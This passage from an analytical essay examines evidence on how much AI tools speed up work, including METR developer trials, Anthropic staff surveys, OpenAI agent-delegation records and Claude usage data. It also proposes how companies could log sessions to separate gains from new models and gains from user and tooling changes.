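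All of these experiments study people working individually on short tasks, and many use models from 2023 and 2024. Participants had no chance to gain experience over months, share what they learned with colleagues or reorganise a job around AI. The image experiment also did not move people from a generator they knew well to a new one, so it could not measure how old habits slow adaptation. The experiments therefore measure only the fastest part of the ecosystem's response.

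*Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes two longer studies that Merali plans to run. One will test different models on machine-learning research that takes several days, which is much closer to the work that matters for takeoff. The other, ECONbench, will have a standing panel of professionals repeat standard tasks whenever a company releases a major model. Panel members will gain experience between releases, so a simple comparison over time would mix the effects of practice and better weights. Merali could separate these effects by randomly giving some members an older model each time, for as long as its developer keeps it available.

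## Field trials, usage records and staff surveys

Researchers can use field trials, company usage records and staff surveys to track how people use AI in their own jobs over months, with tools they chose themselves. But models, tools and skills all change at the same time, so researchers usually see only the combined effect.

### METR's developer trials

METR's early trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they thought it had sped them up, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

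The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
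| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero. But the returning developers' uplift was about 1.45 times what it was in the early trial (1.19 divided by 0.82). If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the true factor could be from about 1.05 to 2.0.

Even a precise figure would not show how much came from better models. A trial that randomises access to AI measures *T*₀ / *T*(*m*, *e*), where *T*₀ is the time a task takes without AI and *T*(*m*, *e*) is the time with model *m* in ecosystem *e*. Between rounds, both *m* and *e* changed. According to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, participants in early 2025 mostly used models like Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Over the rest of the year, newer models came out, many open-source developers switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and everyone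 had more time to practise.

*T*₀ may have changed as well. One developer in the later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people get out of practice and take 10% longer without AI, measured uplift rises by 10% even though AI is no more useful than before.

METR's main concern is that developers avoided the trial, or kept tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI. METR therefore thinks the later estimates probably understate the true speedup.

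This kind of selection can completely hide growth in the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. At first, AI halves the time for two of them and makes no difference to the rest. The developer submits all ten, and the trial measures a saving of 10%. A year later, AI saves 80% on four tasks and 10% on the other six, but the developer submits only those six. The trial again measures a saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten tasks has risen to 38%.

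A reanalysis of the later data supports the idea that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Tasks that developers never submitted could have had much larger gains.

The trials provide little evidence about the value of experience with AI tools. The returning developers gained 14 points more than the new ones, but that difference could be noise, and the two groups worked on different projects. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. These designs could improve the estimate of total uplift, but they would not show how much of it comes from model progress and how much from ecosystem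 progress.

### Staff surveys

Anthropic asks its staff how much AI increases their productivity. The AI Futures forecasters use these surveys in their uplift extrapolation and read them as showing that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The surveys have no comparison group, and over those months the staff got new models (including Claude Mythos Preview), newer versions of Claude Code, and more practice at supervising agents.

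The surveys also changed. METR (2026) notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the Mythos Preview survey was a Slack poll of 130 people. For Opus 4.6, 16 people gave estimates ranging from 30% to 700% extra productivity, with a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer lowers the mean to about 115%. The figure of 4 for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less weight, so the two results are not directly comparable.

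The forecasters argue that overestimates by staff would not affect the growth rate unless the bias had grown. This is true if staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, but METR's early trial measured the error in percentage points of working time. An uplift of 1.25 means that tasks take 80% as long as they would without AI, and an uplift of 4 means 25%. Adding the 40-point error from METR's trial gives 120% and 65%, or uplifts of 0.83 and 1.54. Uplift would then have nearly doubled instead of more than tripling, and uplift minus one would have started negative, so it would have no doubling time. Anthropic's staff may judge their own speed much better than METR's developers did, but nobody has tested this.

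It is also unclear what a 4x productivity gain means. One interpretation, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. An engineer who finishes coding tasks four times as fast may give the company a smaller gain than this, because coding is only part of the job.

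METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of the day on ordinary work and one hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 27 hours without AI, so the researcher worked about 3.4 times as fast. If the dashboard is worth only as much as another hour of ordinary work, the gain in value is zero.

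The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Uplift minus one therefore had a doubling time of about seven months over the first year, and respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. The raw answers from Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about two months. Some of that difference may come from Anthropic's earlier access to strong models and greater concentration on coding, and some from its staff being asked about speed rather than value.

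People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. On average, respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months but agents for only 7, so many of them learned to supervise agents while the models were improving. However, people who benefit most from a tool are also likely to use it for longer. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the early trial's results, reported the lowest value gains of any group.

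### OpenAI's records of delegated work

Usage records avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined the tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out uncertain cases. A November update, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

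| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Such a change could have a large effect. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Even if both rates stayed constant, moving from only serving-code tasks to a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% serving code would raise average success from 25% to 46%. The real shift was probably smaller, though OpenAI reports that monitoring became a notably larger use of agents between January and August. If researchers started to delegate harder tasks within each time band, that could bias the figures in the other direction.

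Spending rose even faster than success. At public prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson fitted a trend to this growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Larger budgets allow more attempts, which can raise the success rate without new model weights. An agent with a 23% chance of success would reach about 41% with two independent attempts and 54% with three, if it could always recognise a correct result. The real benefit would be smaller because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

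The measure also depends on how readily researchers intervene. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included at least one human intervention. Suppose agents complete 60% of such tasks, 33% with help and 27% without. If a third of the interventions were unnecessary, and researchers came to trust the agents enough to stop making them, unaided success would rise to 38% even though the agents had not improved.

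A rough calculation suggests that time horizons grew no faster in OpenAI's records than in tests with simple scaffolds, despite so many changes at once. With each band taken at its midpoint, three and six hours, METR's curve fits the March figures with a 50% time horizon of about 0.9 hours and the October figures with one of about 2.4 hours. That is a 2.6-fold increase in seven months, whereas METR's doubling time of 131 days implies an increase of about 3.1-fold. The calculation relies on two points per curve, and OpenAI changed its method for the comparison. Still, it gives no sign that better tools and habits at OpenAI added a large gain in unaided success on top of the benchmark trend. If they did, harder tasks must have offset it.

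The ecosystem may have contributed more to the amount of work done. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

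OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If the remaining 60% of a team could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, the agents' uplift would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The uplift would be lower if the team could choose to lose its least productive members. The question was hypothetical, but the implied uplift is far closer to the result of METR's survey of value than to Anthropic's figure of 4.

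### Experienced users of Claude

A company can estimate the benefit of experience by comparing more and less experienced users of the same models at the same time. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) examined a week of Claude conversations from February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation was successful.

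Longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than newer users'. The gap fell to 3 points when Anthropic compared users working on the same narrowly defined tasks, and was 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Both groups had access to the same models that week, so new weights can't explain the gap. It is an ecosystem effect, whether it comes from learning or from the kinds of people in each group.

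Longer-standing users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several steps and less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction, which may be the result of practice. But early adopters may already have been more technical, and people who got poor results may have left. For example, if half of new users succeed 65% of the time and the other half 45%, new users average 55%. If a quarter of the better group and three quarters of the weaker group then leave within six months, those who remain average 60%, which would produce the full 5-point gap even if nobody improved.

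Following the same people over time would remove the differences between types of people, but unlike comparing new and old users on the same day, it would not hold the model fixed. Someone who does better in August than in February has six more months of experience, but is probably also using a newer model. Statisticians have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, date of birth and calendar year, because any two of them determine the third. Anthropic could get around it by following users during a period when their model and scaffold did not change, or by offering training to a random group.

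Even if all of the gap came from learning, the gain would be modest for six months or more of use. But the measure could miss some of what people learn, because experienced users may attempt harder versions of the same task, and a success on a more valuable project counts the same as a success on a trivial one.

The records also show why comparing models by their results in ordinary use is risky. Paying users of Claude's website used the Opus models for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational tasks. They also chose Opus more often for work associated with better-paid occupations. If the strongest model gets the hardest work, its success rate will understate how much better it is than the others.

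### How fast organisations adapt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years under present rules. They think such bottlenecks should be studied and reformed, and ask, for instance, what prevents more testing by computer simulation.

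However, a takeoff could begin inside a few AI companies, which adapt far faster than hospitals or regulators. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. According to The Next Web (2026), the share of OpenAI's employees using it had risen from about 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%. Adoption at OpenAI was very fast by historical standards, but the company sells Codex and supplied all the data.

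AI can also do some of the adapting. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when experiments failed. In 2026, attendance fell at several of these teams' help sessions, one team stopped holding them, and posts in a main support channel declined. OpenAI attributes this partly to agents that are good at troubleshooting its research systems. Workers can also share skill files, so others don't have to learn everything by trial and error. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used skill files.

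However, people still have to adapt to AI after they adopt it. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users at OpenAI seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of AI a day, almost ten times as much as the median researcher. Some of this gap reflects different kinds of work, and heavy spending may be wasteful. But if even part of the gap reflects skill, a leading AI company has yet to use a good deal of what its existing models can do.

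Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt that rapid adoption by AI companies will be enough is the widening gap they see between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks such as research. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. OpenAI's records are consistent with humans still doing much of this work, since high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Better organisation can't remove that bottleneck if the agents lack the necessary judgement, but new weights might. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models and scaffolds.

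The disagreement is therefore partly about different outcomes. Slow institutions are a strong reason to expect delays in medicine or law, but a weaker reason to expect them in AI research, where the same company builds the models, writes the tools and employs the users. Delays there depend more on computing power and on how much of the research is still hard to delegate.

Fast adoption also makes past growth a worse guide to the future. If the average user's gain had stayed constant, the rise from 40% to 98% of OpenAI's employees using agents would have multiplied the average gain per employee by almost 2.5, an increase the company cannot repeat. The effect on research was probably smaller, because OpenAI's researchers probably adopted agents earlier than its other staff. Companies that adapt more slowly could keep gaining from wider adoption for years after their models stopped improving,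 much as hidden investments pay off late in the productivity J-curve.

### What a company could log

AI companies already store most of the data needed to divide these gains. For each session with an agent, they would have to keep a few facts together:

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | Separates new weights from longer thinking |
| Scaffold version, with its tools, instructions and skill files | Dates each change outside the weights |
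| The user's previous sessions and months of experience with agents | Allows comparisons between new and practised users |
| The task, with an estimate of human time made before work starts | Shows whether people are delegating different work |
| Tokens, number of attempts and human interventions | Separates better results from larger budgets and greater trust |
| The outcome, judged by someone who doesn't know which model was used | Keeps expectations about a model from affecting its score |

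A model stays the same for users between updates, so if success on comparable tasks keeps rising during that time, the cause must lie in the ecosystem. A sudden jump on the day of a release suggests a model effect. The exact version matters because some companies, such as Cursor, retrain their models every few hours. Dates alone are not enough to separate the two effects if a company releases a new scaffold on the same day as a new model, or if people save their hardest tasks for the release.

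Random assignment would solve that problem. After a researcher submits a task, the software could assign a small share of sessions to an older model without showing which model it chose. Suppose the current model completes 46% of tasks alone in October, and the March model completes 30% of tasks from the same pool. The newer weights then add 16 points in October's ecosystem. The other 7 points of the rise from 23% to 46% come from a combination of better scaffolds, more skilled users and a different choice of tasks. Also running some sessions in the March scaffold would measure the scaffold's contribution and show whether the newer model gains more from the newer scaffold than the older one does.

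This need not disrupt much work. If 5% of 10,000 monthly sessions were assigned to the older model, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be about 4.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because sessions by the same person tend to be alike. In this example, the older model would cause about 80 extra failures among the 10,000 sessions. Researchers might guess which model they had and give up on it early, so the analysis should count every session under the model originally assigned, including abandoned sessions.

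An older model is also more acceptable to developers than no AI. Those who refuse to do half their work by hand might agree to use last spring's agent for one session in twenty. Companies could also replay stored tasks on old models without interrupting anyone's work, but the replay would use instructions written for the current model and would leave out any help people gave it during the task.

Measuring the effect of employees' skill requires a separate experiment. A company could train a random half of its new employees to supervise agents, then compare how much the training helps with the older and newer models.

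Randomly assigned sessions cannot capture changes in how teams organise their work, because a team designs its procedures around the best model available and would not redesign them for one session in twenty. Measuring the effect of those changes would require assigning whole teams to an older model for months, which is expensive, and imprecise with only a few teams. A cheaper option is to give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others, which would measure the immediate benefit of the new weights and the first weeks of adjustment to them.
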